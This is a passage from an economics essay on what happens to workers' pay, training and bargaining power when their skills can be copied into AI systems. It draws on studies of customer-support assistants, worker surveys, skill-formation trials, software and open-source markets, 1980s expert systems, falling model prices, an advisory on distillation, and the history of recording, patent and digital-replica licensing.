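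Agents earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets, which managers estimated at 20% to 40% of take-home pay. The managers thought the assistant might have raised some bonuses, but warned that companies usually raise the targets when too many people meet them. Suppose the target was 2.5 problems an hour and a top agent solved 2.8, both before and after the assistant arrived. If the company raised the target by 15%, to just under 2.9, the agent would lose the bonus because weaker colleagues had improved. The authors could not check whether this happened.

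One manager said that some contact centres now ask their strongest agents to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. This makes supplying the skill a recognised part of their job, though they may not be paid extra for it.

### Would workers hold back?

The support agents had little chance to object. Cullen and colleagues tested what workers would do if they understood how recordings of their work could be used. In early 2025 they recruited 1,039 full-time US workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and showed each worker one of two short animated videos. Both videos described AI that could handle difficult customers, file expense reports and make slides. Only one explained that AI can learn these tasks from recordings of employees doing them.

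The authors then asked about five ways of sharing knowledge, including recording a demonstration, writing detailed documentation and handing over work-related messages from personal accounts. Average unwillingness to share across the five was 35% higher among people who had seen the video about training. They were also more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, but this difference could have been due to chance.

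Not everyone who watched the video understood its point. Viewers answered an average of 1.5 out of three questions about training data correctly, compared with 1.0 in the other group. Workers who fully understood the point might react more strongly.

The authors tested participants' willingness to sell a skill they all had, answering surveys. They asked what payment people would want for a 100-minute survey that would help an AI model answer as they would. People who had seen the training video asked for $13 (25%) more than the others, although this too could have been chance. Some participants also read a warning that the researchers might use other people's data if the price was too high. Among them, the gap was only $4 (10%). These figures imply that the warning lowered the average asking price from roughly $65 to $44 among people who had seen the training video. Workers seem to understand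 that their data can substitute for one another's, as the authors assume in their model.

In the comparison group, only 14% disagreed that an employer who pays for work should own recordings of how it is done. About 6% strongly disagreed, and that share was nearly twice as high among people who had seen the training video. Those who had seen the video also answered questions about new rules, and about 70% liked the idea of owning and selling their own work data. Just under 10% would accept a pay cut of a tenth or more in return, and most would take no cut for a rule they supported.

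A March 2026 version of the paper, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, includes a stronger test. The authors offered 971 Prolific participants a $10 bonus for the use of their past survey answers. Of those who had watched a video about AI training, 41% refused, compared with 25% of those who had watched an equivalent video without that information. In this version, the video about AI training mentioned that survey answers could themselves train AI, so it was directly relevant to their choice.

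Refusing real money is better evidence than a stated intention. But turning down a survey company means giving up $10, while refusing an employer could mean losing a job. Most workers may not get the choice. In an OECD survey that Cullen and colleagues cite, about three-quarters of US firms said they collected data through monitoring, and 90% of those did not let workers opt out. Under any policy, workers can still withhold skill in quieter ways, such as leaving documentation vague, but the only evidence on this is participants' own predictions, made minutes after watching a video. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and others may have been reluctant to admit that they would work more slowly on purpose.

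### Turning expertise into instructions for AI agents

An employer can now copy some expertise without training a model by writing an "agent skill", a package of instructions and examples that an AI agent reads before doing a particular kind of task. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, studied whether professionals would allow this with their own work. They ran an experiment in which 61 people who worked in human resources, management, sales or marketing gave written answers. They did not interview anyone in person.

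Each participant handled a simulated case from their own field. In the human resources case, an employee complained privately about a manager and asked that nobody file the complaint. Participants decided what to do, wrote down their reasons and answered questions from two simulated co-workers. An AI model then wrote a skill based on this material, which participants could correct. Finally, half of the participants decided whether to let AI systems reuse the material in a company repository, and the other half decided whether to let human professionals reuse it.

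Of the 30 people asked about AI, 23 agreed (77%), compared with 30 of the 31 asked about human colleagues (97%). The difference is statistically significant, but it would have missed the usual 5% threshold if one fewer person had refused AI. People made broadly similar choices when Song and colleagues asked them to contribute the skill to a real repository.

Of those who agreed to AI reuse, 87% shared their decisions, 87% shared their written reasoning, and 65% shared their conversations. They worried about exposing personal matters, or about an AI system missing the context. But the group asked about human colleagues withheld conversations about as often, so this seems to be ordinary discretion. Concern about being copied was clearest in the explanations, where five people in the AI group feared that sharing might lead to their replacement, compared with one in the other group. Eight people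 in the AI group mentioned helping others as a reason to share, compared with 16 in the other group.

People in the AI group also said that credit and continuing control would make them more willing to contribute, and they rated both more highly than the other group did. Some wanted notice whenever an agent used their knowledge, or the right to withdraw it later.

A firm hardly needs the people who refuse if their colleagues know the same things, as in the example of Ana and Ben. The experiment was too small to show whether those who refused knew anything unusual. Participants were also giving up an hour's work on an invented case for a $10 fee, rather than the methods their own careers depended on.

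A larger experiment is under way inside a consulting firm. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026) registered it in July 2026 as *Creating AI Coworkers*. The firm invites about 5,000 employees to build AI agents from their own knowledge, and teams in a randomly chosen half can earn recognition, promotion opportunities and intellectual property they can take with them if they leave. The researchers will also ask whether people would sign up if a given number of similar colleagues did. The answers will bear on the prediction that workers become more willing to share once others have shared. There are no results yet.

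### Learning a skill while AI does part of the work

A trainee who uses AI may produce more at first but take longer to become an expert. Shen and Tamkin tested this in 2026 with 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Those randomly given access to AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz without it, and they did not finish the learning task significantly faster. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) adds that developers who handed the work over to the AI scored lowest. Because developers chose how to use the AI, those who delegated may already have been less able or less interested.

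*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews this trial and others that randomly varied people's access to AI or the kind of help it gave. The table shows how people who had used AI performed afterwards without it, compared with people who had not used it.

| Participants | Help from AI | Later performance without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 52 software developers | Free use while learning a library | 17% lower |
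| About 1,000 high-school students | Maths tutor that would give answers | 17% lower |
| Same trial, another group | Maths tutor that gave hints | No detectable difference |
| 1,222 people in several trials | Help with short problems | 0.42 standard deviations lower |
| 120 people | Unrestricted chatbot while studying | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| 211 people | Assistant while studying | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
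| 968 people | Comments on their attempts at empathic communication | 0.98 standard deviations higher on most measures |

Most of these trials test school subjects or general abilities. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports one of the experiments behind the figure for 1,222 people, in which 354 participants solved fraction problems. Participants who could simply ask the AI for an answer did worse and gave up more readily once it was gone.

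The positive results are just as strong as the negative ones. In Contractor and Reyes's trial of 211 people, a gain of 0.27 standard deviations put the average AI user ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Most of that gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain ideas, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it. In Kumar and colleagues' empathy trial, participants did all the communicating and the AI only commented. The average participant finished ahead of about 84% of the comparison group in a skill that matters in many service jobs.

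Fan concludes that the effect probably depends on who does the thinking, but notes that researchers have randomly assigned only the type of tool, not how people use it. The customer-support results don't fit this explanation well, because the agents who relied most on the AI's suggestions appeared to learn the most. They may have learned from seeing how a real customer responded to each suggestion, which a developer who pastes in finished code does not see. Or they may have only memorised some useful phrases, which would make them faster when the AI failed without deepening their understanding.

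Part of the learning loss in some studies may reflect less practice. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who used AI with 26 who did not. Right after the session, 85% of those without AI accurately recalled a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those with it. But the students without AI had worked almost twice as long on one of the tasks. An employer would want to know how much people learn per hour, and on that measure the AI group may have lost little. Less practice does not explain Shen and Tamkin's result, because the developers who used AI in that study saved no significant time.

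People who ask for help may also differ from those who don't. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who never asked. The researchers randomised the cost of asking, but participants still chose whether to ask, and weaker solvers may have needed more help.

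If the kind of help affects learning this much, it also matters who chooses the tool. Employers benefit from a worker's output immediately, but because of Becker's problem they may gain little from what the worker learns. They may therefore prefer tools that give answers. In the school maths trial, output and learning did not conflict, since students also did better on their practice problems with hints than with answers. Nobody has shown whether hints would also improve the immediate output of junior lawyers or programmers on a deadline.

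Experts might lose skills they already have. In a study of 19 experienced doctors, the share of colonoscopies in which they found a precancerous growth without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics began using AI routinely. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt this result. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly. The study was also not a randomised trial, so it is weak evidence that experts lose a skill when it is copied.

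### Short trials and long careers

Learning to be a surgeon or a lawyer takes years, but the longest follow-up among the trials in the table is 45 days. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), results like Shen and Tamkin's do not establish a lasting loss of skill. A developer who does badly on a quiz about a software library might learn it within a week of using it at work. Small losses could also add up over a long apprenticeship, and no trial has run long enough to show which happens.

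The customer-support study followed people for months in a real job, but it covers one company with a fairly stable product and an assistant, built on GPT-3, that could only advise. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the weakest workers can lose their advantage once a system with the same knowledge can work alone, so the gains of new agents in 2021 are a poor guide to how they would fare with a system that answers customers itself.

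A change in output also does not show how wages changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could have handled the same number of problems with about 12% fewer hours of work. It might have cut jobs, or shorter waits might have led more customers to ask for help. The researchers could not observe wages, total employment, or whether the company began hiring less skilled people.

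The assistant could have strengthened or weakened the company's incentive to train people. Among agents in their first six months, the share who left fell by about 10 percentage points, from 25%, although managers may have favoured people they expected to stay when choosing who got the assistant. An agent who stays longer gives the company more time to recover what it spends on coaching. But if a beginner with the assistant can match an agent with more than six months' experience, the company has less to gain from coaching.

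## The record of software markets

Firms have been able to copy finished software for almost nothing since the 1970s, yet programmers have stayed well paid. In 2000, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, applications software engineers earned an average of about $70,000 a year, compared with $33,000 for all occupations. In 2024, software developers averaged about $145,000 and all workers about $68,000. The internet removed the cost of mailing disks between those years, but the ratio of developers' pay to average pay was about 2.1 in both.

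Employment grew too. The bureau counted about 700,000 software engineers in 2000 and 1.7 million software developers in 2024. It separately counts "computer programmers", who mainly turn other people's designs into working code, and their number fell from about 585,000 to about 120,000. Their relative median pay also fell, from 85% of what application engineers earned to 74% of what developers earned. Some of this change came from employers giving similar jobs new titles, and some of the work went to cheaper programmers abroad. Together, the two groups still grew by about 40%, roughly twice as fast as total US employment.

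### Why cheap copies did not lower programmers' pay

Suppose 2,000 hours of programming add a feature worth $1 a year to each user. With 500 users, the feature is worth $500 a year, or 25 cents for each hour of programming. With five million users, it is worth $5 million a year, or $2,500 for each hour. Cheap copying therefore raised the maximum a firm could afford to pay programmers. Programmers didn't earn $2,500 an hour, because plenty of other people could have written the feature, but firms had good reason to keep hiring.

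Copying could also have reduced the number of jobs. If a thousand companies each employ two people to maintain a payroll program, and a software house with 50 programmers sells all of them a better one, 2,000 jobs could shrink to 50. But several software houses wrote competing payroll programs, and their customers soon wanted the programs connected to their banks and time clocks. A great deal of programming also serves a single employer with needs that no packaged product meets. Demand for new software seems to have responded strongly to its falling cost.

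Copying a program did not copy the ability to write the next one. The compiler came closest to being a copy of a programming skill, because it translates readable code into the machine instructions that programmers once wrote by hand. Programmers moved on to the parts of the job that compilers couldn't do.

An AI model that writes programs removes the condition this record depends on. If a model can produce the feature for $20 of compute, the feature is still worth $5 million a year to its users, but the firm has no reason to pay a programmer much more than $20 for it. The history is good evidence that people want a lot more software when it gets cheaper, which should help anyone whose work the model can't do, such as finding out what a hospital needs from a records system. But it is poor evidence that programmers will be paid to meet the extra demand, and losses among beginners may not show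 up in averages for the whole occupation.

### Who gains when copies are free

Anyone can use, copy and change open-source software, usually without payment. *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimates its worth in two ways. According to The Decoder's *Open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation*, the researchers combined a census of open-source code inside companies' products with data on the code that runs companies' websites. Paying programmers to rewrite all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that used a package had to write its own version, the cost would be $8.8 trillion. The world spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, so companies' total spending would have to rise to about 3.5 times that level.

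The second figure is about 2,100 times the first because it counts the same work again for each user. It overstates what companies would lose if open-source software vanished, since most would buy a database rather than each write their own. Even if 20 rival vendors each rewrote everything, the total cost would be $83 billion, or about 1% of $8.8 trillion.

The estimate is also uncertain. *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024) gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. According to Heise's *Harvard study*, software written in the Go programming language accounts for more than $5 trillion of the central figure, although rewriting it once would cost only about $800 million. An error in counting the users of a few popular Go packages could therefore change the total substantially.

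The two figures are more useful as limits on what open-source developers could have earned. A monopolist that charged each company just under the cost of writing its own version would collect nearly $8.8 trillion. If rivals could freely enter the market and rewrite the packages, competition would hold the total closer to $4.15 billion plus a normal profit. Open-source developers charge nothing for copies, so all of this value goes first to users. Many users are firms that build the code into products they sell, and how much of the value they pass on to customers depends on how hard they compete.

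About 3,000 developers, 5% of those in the data, account for 93% of the cost of writing this code once and 96% of the cost if every user had to write it again. The first share comes to about $1.3 million per developer, or nine years' pay for an average US developer, and the second to $2.8 billion per developer.

Contributors do get paid in other ways. In a 2020 survey by the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers, about half of contributors said their employers paid them to work on open-source software. Employers often do this because they sell a complementary product. Google, for example, developed the Go programming language and gives it away, but sells the cloud computing on which many Go programs run. Contributors can also build a reputation. Il-Horn Hann and colleagues followed contributors to Apache, which makes widely used web-server software, and found that those who rose in the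 project's ranks earned more in their regular jobs, while contributing more code made no difference to pay by itself. But many maintainers, who look after a package once it exists, get neither kind of reward. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays some maintainers, 60% said they were unpaid.

A developer's reputation is worth money because an employer can copy the developer's existing code but has to hire the developer to get more. If a model could write equally good code, free packages would be just as useful, but the reputation earned by writing them would be worth less. Developers who contribute in the hope of getting a better job would then have less reason to do so.

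### The soup expert

In the 1980s, some companies tried to copy the skill itself. Aldo Cimino, who was about to retire from Campbell Soup after 44 years, was one of the people who best understood the large cookers that sterilised the company's cans. In 1985 Campbell built an expert system from his knowledge, with help from Texas Instruments. Oravec writes in *Canning Knowledge* that Campbell reportedly designed the system to replace Cimino so that the company would not have to train apprentices.

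Oravec says the system worked out how long to cook the soup, but a display panel from the time, The Computer Museum's *Expert Systems*, describes it as a way of diagnosing faults in the cookers. The panel's sample rule supports that second account. Under the rule, if the temperature is wrong at one of a cooker's cooling sprays, and the valve has not opened even though the air signals to and from the controller are correct, the valve is faulty. The program started from a possible fault and worked backwards through about 150 such rules, prompting the operator for the facts it needed.

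Programmers known as knowledge engineers got rules like these from an expert in what Time's *How to Clone an Expert* calls a "painstaking debriefing". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought such rules left out what distinguishes an expert. According to *Computer Chronicles Revisited 55*, he argued on television in early 1986 that beginners follow rules, while experienced people recognise a situation and do what worked before. He expected rule-based programs to perform only 80% or 90% as well as experts, and suggested calling them "competent systems". That shortfall could be expensive for a cannery, because its staff could presumably already handle the easy faults and needed Cimino for the rest.

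These systems were cheap compared with the savings their owners reported. Most of the computer systems shown at a 1985 AI conference started at $50,000, according to Time. The magazine's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that a system IBM introduced in 1986 to find faults in disk drives cost roughly $100,000 at first and saved the company $12 million a year. At that rate, it recovered its initial cost in about three days. The AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum told the magazine that every system he and his co-authors had looked at raised productivity more than tenfold, but he was writing a book of success stories, so these systems were probably not typical.

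Cimino probably got little beyond his salary. The usual accounts mention no share of the savings, and an employee would not normally have had a claim to one. The museum's panel credits Campbell and Texas Instruments but does not name Cimino. He should have had a strong bargaining position, since the company had few other people to ask. But he was about to leave anyway, so copying his skill could not lower his future wages, and he had little reason to hold back. The apprentices whom Campbell would otherwise have trained were the ones who stood to lose.

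Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced what became of the first commercial expert systems by telephoning the companies that had built applications listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 most of the systems had fallen out of use, while about a third were still thriving. The failures were usually due to users never accepting the system, the company losing its developers, or nobody managing the change from building the system to maintaining it, rather than to poor technical performance or disappointing savings.

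Software Memories' *AI memories* puts more weight on the technology. Large collections of rules were hard to debug and update, and the method assumed that the necessary rules already existed in an expert's head. The two explanations are compatible, because rules that are hard to maintain make a company more dependent on the people who wrote them. A firm that copied its expert to avoid relying on one scarce person could end up relying on a knowledge engineer who was also scarce.

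Maintaining a copied skill adds to the cost of training and running it. If a cannery changed the design of its valves, some of the rules would become wrong, and by then the expert might have retired without training an apprentice, who would have kept learning. This was less of a problem for a company that kept its expert. Ford was building a system to reproduce the reasoning of Gordy Kujawski, who took calls from dealers across the United States about engine faults they couldn't diagnose. If Kujawski stayed on, the system could handle familiar faults while he worked on new engines and corrected the rules.

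### The price of last year's ability

Today's AI developers update a model by retraining it on new data instead of rewriting rules. They also sell access to their models at published prices, so researchers can track the price of a fixed level of ability over time.

Epoch AI, a research group, found that the price of matching a given score on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the score. The price of matching the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year.

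In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a slower but still rapid decline, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and late 2025. Epoch AI had compared prices per unit of text. Newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of completing the whole test. They also left out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast because the market was new. At those rates, work that initially cost $10 would cost between 10 and 40 cents two years later.

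The rate of decline varied widely around the average. On the science questions, the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while that of the lowest scores fell only 1.7-fold. For software engineering, the benchmark most relevant to programmers' pay, Gundlach and colleagues had just 21 prices, too few to establish that the price had fallen at all. To use a model on a job rather than a test, an employer also has to pay someone to set up the task and check the result, and those costs need not fall with the price of the model.

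Part of the decline comes from cheaper chips and stronger competition. After allowing for both, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. In the earlier example from Restrepo's model, a worker earned $20 an hour by saving four units of compute worth $5 each. A year later, the same work would take 1.33 units, and the wage would fall to $6.67 unless compute became more valuable or the worker could switch to work that is harder to automate.

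Although the price of last year's level of ability falls sharply, the best available models remain expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the benchmarks on current models stayed flat or rose, because developers kept releasing larger models that reasoned for longer.

### Margins that have to pay for the next model

That pattern helps explain how developers can charge well above their running costs. The Information reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's compute margin had reached about 70% that October, up from 52% at the end of 2024. Compute margin is the share of revenue from paying users left after the cost of running models for them, so at 70% customers paid about $3.30 for every dollar of running cost.

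In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that hardware for one day's service cost about $87,000, and that the day's use would have brought in about $562,000 if all of it had been billed at the full price of its R1 model. Actual revenue was much lower because DeepSeek gave away its chatbot and offered discounts.

Hanson's rule predicts a price only slightly above the running cost once equally good copies compete. The developers' margins are consistent with this rule because the margins must also cover training and research, and because the most expensive models have few close rivals at release. *Epoch AI's Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that, according to media reports, most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 went neither to serving customers nor to training the models it released. Much of it went to experiments. A developer can therefore earn 70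 cents on each dollar of sales and still lose money overall.

A developer can't stop spending on new models and keep earning from an old one for long, because others soon give away one that is as good. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these models trail the leading ones by a few months. Epoch AI found that even the best open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card were at most about a year behind on several measures. Both estimates rely on benchmarks, and an open model that matches a leading one on a benchmark may still do worse at long or unusual tasks.

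A first copy pays for itself only if its maker's lead over rivals lasts long enough. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $200 million a month after running costs until a rival matches it, and nothing afterwards. A six-month lead brings in $1.2 billion, enough to justify the training, but a four-month lead brings in only $800 million. Anything that helps rivals catch up two months sooner would therefore stop the investment. Boldrin and Levine's inventors also depend on this head start when demand is weak.

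### Distillation and the length of the lead

US security agencies believe that Chinese developers have found such a shortcut. In a September 2026 joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of systematically extracting abilities from American models. The agencies wrote that the six had collected billions of tokens (the pieces of words that models process) over millions of requests since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and reached the models through resellers that hide a customer's location.

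Distillation is cheap compared with training from scratch. Ten billion tokens of a leading model's answers would cost $200,000 at an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens. The buyer still needs a capable model of its own and the compute to train it on those answers. The agencies argue that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the value of the extracted data.

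They accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, so if they are right, the copying must have begun within three months of the release. That doesn't establish that Kimi-K3 became as good as Fable 5, or how much the data improved it.

Other details in the advisory are less convincing. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and the original R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the printed dates cannot be right.

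Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, before the advisory appeared, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers do routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation isn't in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

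The sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. The agencies call it the core of the six companies' development strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's separate figures on campaigns against Claude measure its role across China's AI industry. The number of tokens a company collected doesn't show how far behind it would be without them.

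Selling only a model's work, and never the model itself, therefore gives the first copy limited protection, because the work is what a rival needs for training. The agencies recommend that developers watch for suspicious patterns of use, share information with one another and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers would also harm honest customers whom a developer suspected by mistake. A developer could avoid the problem by using its best model only in-house. The model could still earn money by speeding up the developer's research, but the developer would give up the sales that were supposed to cover the cost of training.

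## The record of licensing markets: recordings, patents and digital replicas

A developer that keeps its best model in-house protects the first copy by giving up sales. Performers and inventors have usually licensed their copies instead, letting others use them in return for payment. Recordings, patents and digital replicas of actors differ greatly in who collects the payment and in what happens to people in the same trade who aren't copied.

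### Television and the entertainers who stayed off it

Before television, a successful American entertainer typically played to a live audience of a few hundred people. Early television stations mostly filmed live and near their antennas, so each new station gave performers in its city a much larger audience. Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, used these station openings to test Rosen's theory that a bigger market helps the best performers most. In an earlier draft, Koenig estimated that a station nearly tripled the audiences of top entertainers.

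Koenig compared 722 local labour markets, using census data from 1940 to 1970 on actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers. The government used fixed characteristics such as population to decide which places got stations first, so launch dates did not depend on how well local entertainers were doing.

A local station raised the share of entertainers whose pay put them in the top 1% of all US workers from about 4% to 8%. The number of entertainers between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose by about half, though that could be due to chance. There were fewer entertainment jobs at every pay level from the 25th percentile to the 90th, and more at the bottom.

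Entertainers' total employment fell by about 13% in places that could receive a television signal, though the true fall could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. Signals reached well beyond the cities that had studios, so a neighbouring town could lose entertainers' jobs without gaining any stars.

A pause in licensing provides a good check on these results. In 1948 the Federal Communications Commission discovered an error in its model of signal interference and stopped licensing stations for four years. Places that had been next in line for a station showed neither the jump in top pay nor the loss of jobs. In the cities that did get stations, top pay did not become more common among doctors, engineers and managers, as it might have if those cities had been booming.

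The videotape recorder, invented in 1956, let stations everywhere show the same recorded programme, and by 1970 the cities with early stations had lost their extra top earners. One of Koenig's examples is Korla Pandit, an organist whose show ran several days a week on a Los Angeles station. Pandit never became a national star, and by the 1960s was reportedly teaching piano and playing at the openings of shopping malls. Broadcasting had made him valuable by letting him reach a whole city, but once a recording could reach every city, stations no longer needed a local star in each.

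Television broadcasters also relied on performers whose training they had not paid for. About 60% of the people who were television stars in 1950 had been in the top tenth of earners in 1940, and many early programmes were versions of vaudeville, a form of variety theatre. *Variety* magazine reported complaints that broadcasters were not developing talent. A writer in another trade magazine answered, "Television is going to be made by stars." Meanwhile, the live stages where those stars had learned their trade were losing audiences to television. Koenig did not measure whether fewer people trained as entertainers as a result.

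Koenig expects a trade that becomes easy to copy to produce stars only if people's talents are distinct and customers care about the difference. Television also copied only performances, not the ability to give new ones.

### The recording ban of 1942

Musicians lost live work to copies earlier than most workers did. Sound films put thousands of cinema musicians out of work around 1930, and jukeboxes and radio stations could play a record in place of a band. The musicians on a record usually received a single fee for the session, however many copies the record sold.

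On 1 August 1942, James Petrillo, the president of the American Federation of Musicians, stopped the union's members from making commercial records. They could still play at concerts and on live radio. He wanted the record companies to pay a royalty to the union, which would spend it on live music.

During the strike, the companies reissued old recordings and recorded singers, whom the union did not represent, with vocal groups in place of the orchestra. Columbia reissued "All or Nothing at All", which Frank Sinatra had recorded with Harry James's band in 1939, and it became a hit in 1943. In effect, the band's earlier work was helping the company resist the band's own union. But old recordings could not supply new dance tunes indefinitely. Decca settled in September 1943, and the two largest companies, RCA Victor and Columbia, conceded in November 1944.

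The companies agreed to pay between a quarter of a cent and five cents for each record sold, depending on its price. At the lowest rate, a record that sold a million copies brought in $2,500. The money went into a fund that hired union musicians to play free concerts in places such as parks, schools and hospitals. Many of these musicians had never made a record. This is the only arrangement in this section that collected money from copies and paid it to the people the copies had displaced.

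The fund paid musicians for occasional concerts but did not bring back steady jobs in theatres and dance bands. The big bands declined after the strike, partly because it had given singers two years with little competition on new records. Wartime costs and changing tastes also hurt the bands, so it is hard to say how much live work there would have been without the strike or the fund.

The fund also divided the union. A 1947 law stopped employers from paying into funds that a union alone controlled, and after a second recording ban in 1948, an independent trustee took over the fund. In the 1950s, studio musicians in Los Angeles objected that sales of their recordings were paying for other people's concerts. They formed a rival union in 1958, and from 1964 the royalties were split between the concert fund and the musicians who had made the records. Ana and Ben face a similar problem in the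 model of recorded work, where equal shares give the worker with the more valuable recordings a reason to leave the union.

### Who gets the money from a patent

Musicians had to strike for their royalty because US federal copyright did not cover sound recordings until 1972. A patent gives its owner a legal right from the start, but the owner is usually the inventor's employer. In *Who Profits from Patents?*, Kline, Petkova and colleagues measured how much of the income from patents goes to employees.

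The researchers linked US patent applications from about 2001 to 2011 to the tax records of firms and their workers. All the firms were first-time applicants, and half had 17 workers or fewer. The researchers compared firms whose applications the patent office initially allowed with firms whose applications it initially rejected, in the same year and area of technology. The two groups had followed similar paths until the decision. Most patents are worth little, so the main results concern the fifth of applications with the highest predicted value.

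Getting a valuable patent raised a firm's surplus (pay plus profits) by about $12,400 per worker per year. Workers received about $3,700 of that in higher pay, or 30 cents of each extra dollar. For a firm with 17 workers, the surplus rose by roughly $211,000 a year, of which workers received about $63,000.

Employees did not share the gains equally. Those who had worked at the firm since the year of the patent application gained about $7,800 a year, an 11% rise, while the pay of new recruits did not detectably change. Most of the gains went to the best-paid quarter of employees and to company officers, and men gained more than women. Inventors gained more than their colleagues, but long-standing employees who had invented nothing still received about 48 cents of each dollar of surplus per worker.

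Kline and colleagues think that firms share this income with the people who would be hardest to replace. They estimate that replacing an established worker costs about as much as a new recruit earns in a year, and that established workers receive about 73% of their replacement cost as extra pay. Fewer of them left after a patent was allowed, especially among those whose pay rose most, which is consistent with firms paying to keep them.

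This implies that workers could earn less if a firm can copy their skills. If copied know-how halved the cost of replacing a worker, and the worker still received 73% of that cost as extra pay, the extra pay would halve too. The patent would earn as much as before, and the firm would keep more of the earnings.

Finnish data show a lower figure for the inventors themselves. *On the Returns to Invention within Firms* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2018) found that inventors collected only 8% of the private gains from an invention between 1988 and 2012. Entrepreneurs got over 44%, blue-collar workers about 26%, and white-collar workers the rest. These shares are for whole groups, so if an invention earned $1 million and the firm had one inventor and 50 blue-collar workers, the inventor would get $80,000 and each blue-collar worker about $5,200. Some of the entrepreneurs' share made up for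 losses before the patent application.

The blue-collar share is surprising given the American results, where gains went mainly to the top half of earners. Dismissing staff is harder in much of Europe than in small American firms, which may give more workers some bargaining power.

### Does a bigger share produce more inventions?

Universities offer the closest evidence on whether a share of licence income makes people work harder. Many own their researchers' inventions and pay the inventor a set share of what the licences earn. An inventor who expects to keep one-third needs $180,000 in licence fees to recoup $60,000 worth of extra work, while one who kept everything would need only $60,000.

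Norwegian professors owned their inventions outright until 2003, when a reform gave the rights to universities and cut the professors' share of the income to about a third. The economists Hans Hvide and Benjamin Jones found that university researchers then started about half as many companies and took out about half as many patents. Measures of the quality of both also fell. But the reform also took away professors' control over their inventions, and some may have minded that more than losing the income.

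Smaller differences in the inventor's share of licence income seem to matter less. Saul Lach and Mark Schankerman found that American universities which paid inventors a higher share earned more from licences, particularly among private universities. Lisa Ouellette and Andrew Tutt later used corrected and more extensive data and found no convincing effect.

Neither result measures how people decide whether to train. The Norwegian professors who stopped patenting had finished training long before, and they still had salaries and academic reputations to work for. Someone deciding whether to spend ten years learning a trade has more at stake, so their response to a change in licence income could be larger. But that income would be further off and harder to predict, which could make the response smaller.

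### Paying an actor's replica by the day

Actors have obtained some of the strongest rights over copies of themselves. After a strike in 2023, their American union, SAG-AFTRA, agreed terms with the studios on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a particular person's voice, likeness or performance. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a studio that wants a replica to perform new material must describe the intended use and get the actor's consent. It can't ask for blanket consent to future projects, and making the replica counts as paid work.

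When the studio uses the replica in the film for which it was made, it must estimate how many days the actor would have worked in person and pay for those days. If an actor earns $2,000 a day and the scenes would have taken four days, the actor gets $8,000, even if the replica is finished in an afternoon. The actor also gets residuals, which are paid when a film is shown again or sold to a new market. To use the replica in a different film, the studio must ask the actor again and negotiate a new fee, which can't be below the union's daily minimum.

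The studio still owns the replica (SAG-AFTRA, *A.I. Digital Replicas*, 2024), but the actor can refuse to let it be used elsewhere and can charge for agreeing. In Cullen and colleagues' model, a firm that owned its workers' recordings could use them to push down pay. The actors' agreement suggests that ownership matters less if the contract limits how the owner can use the copy.

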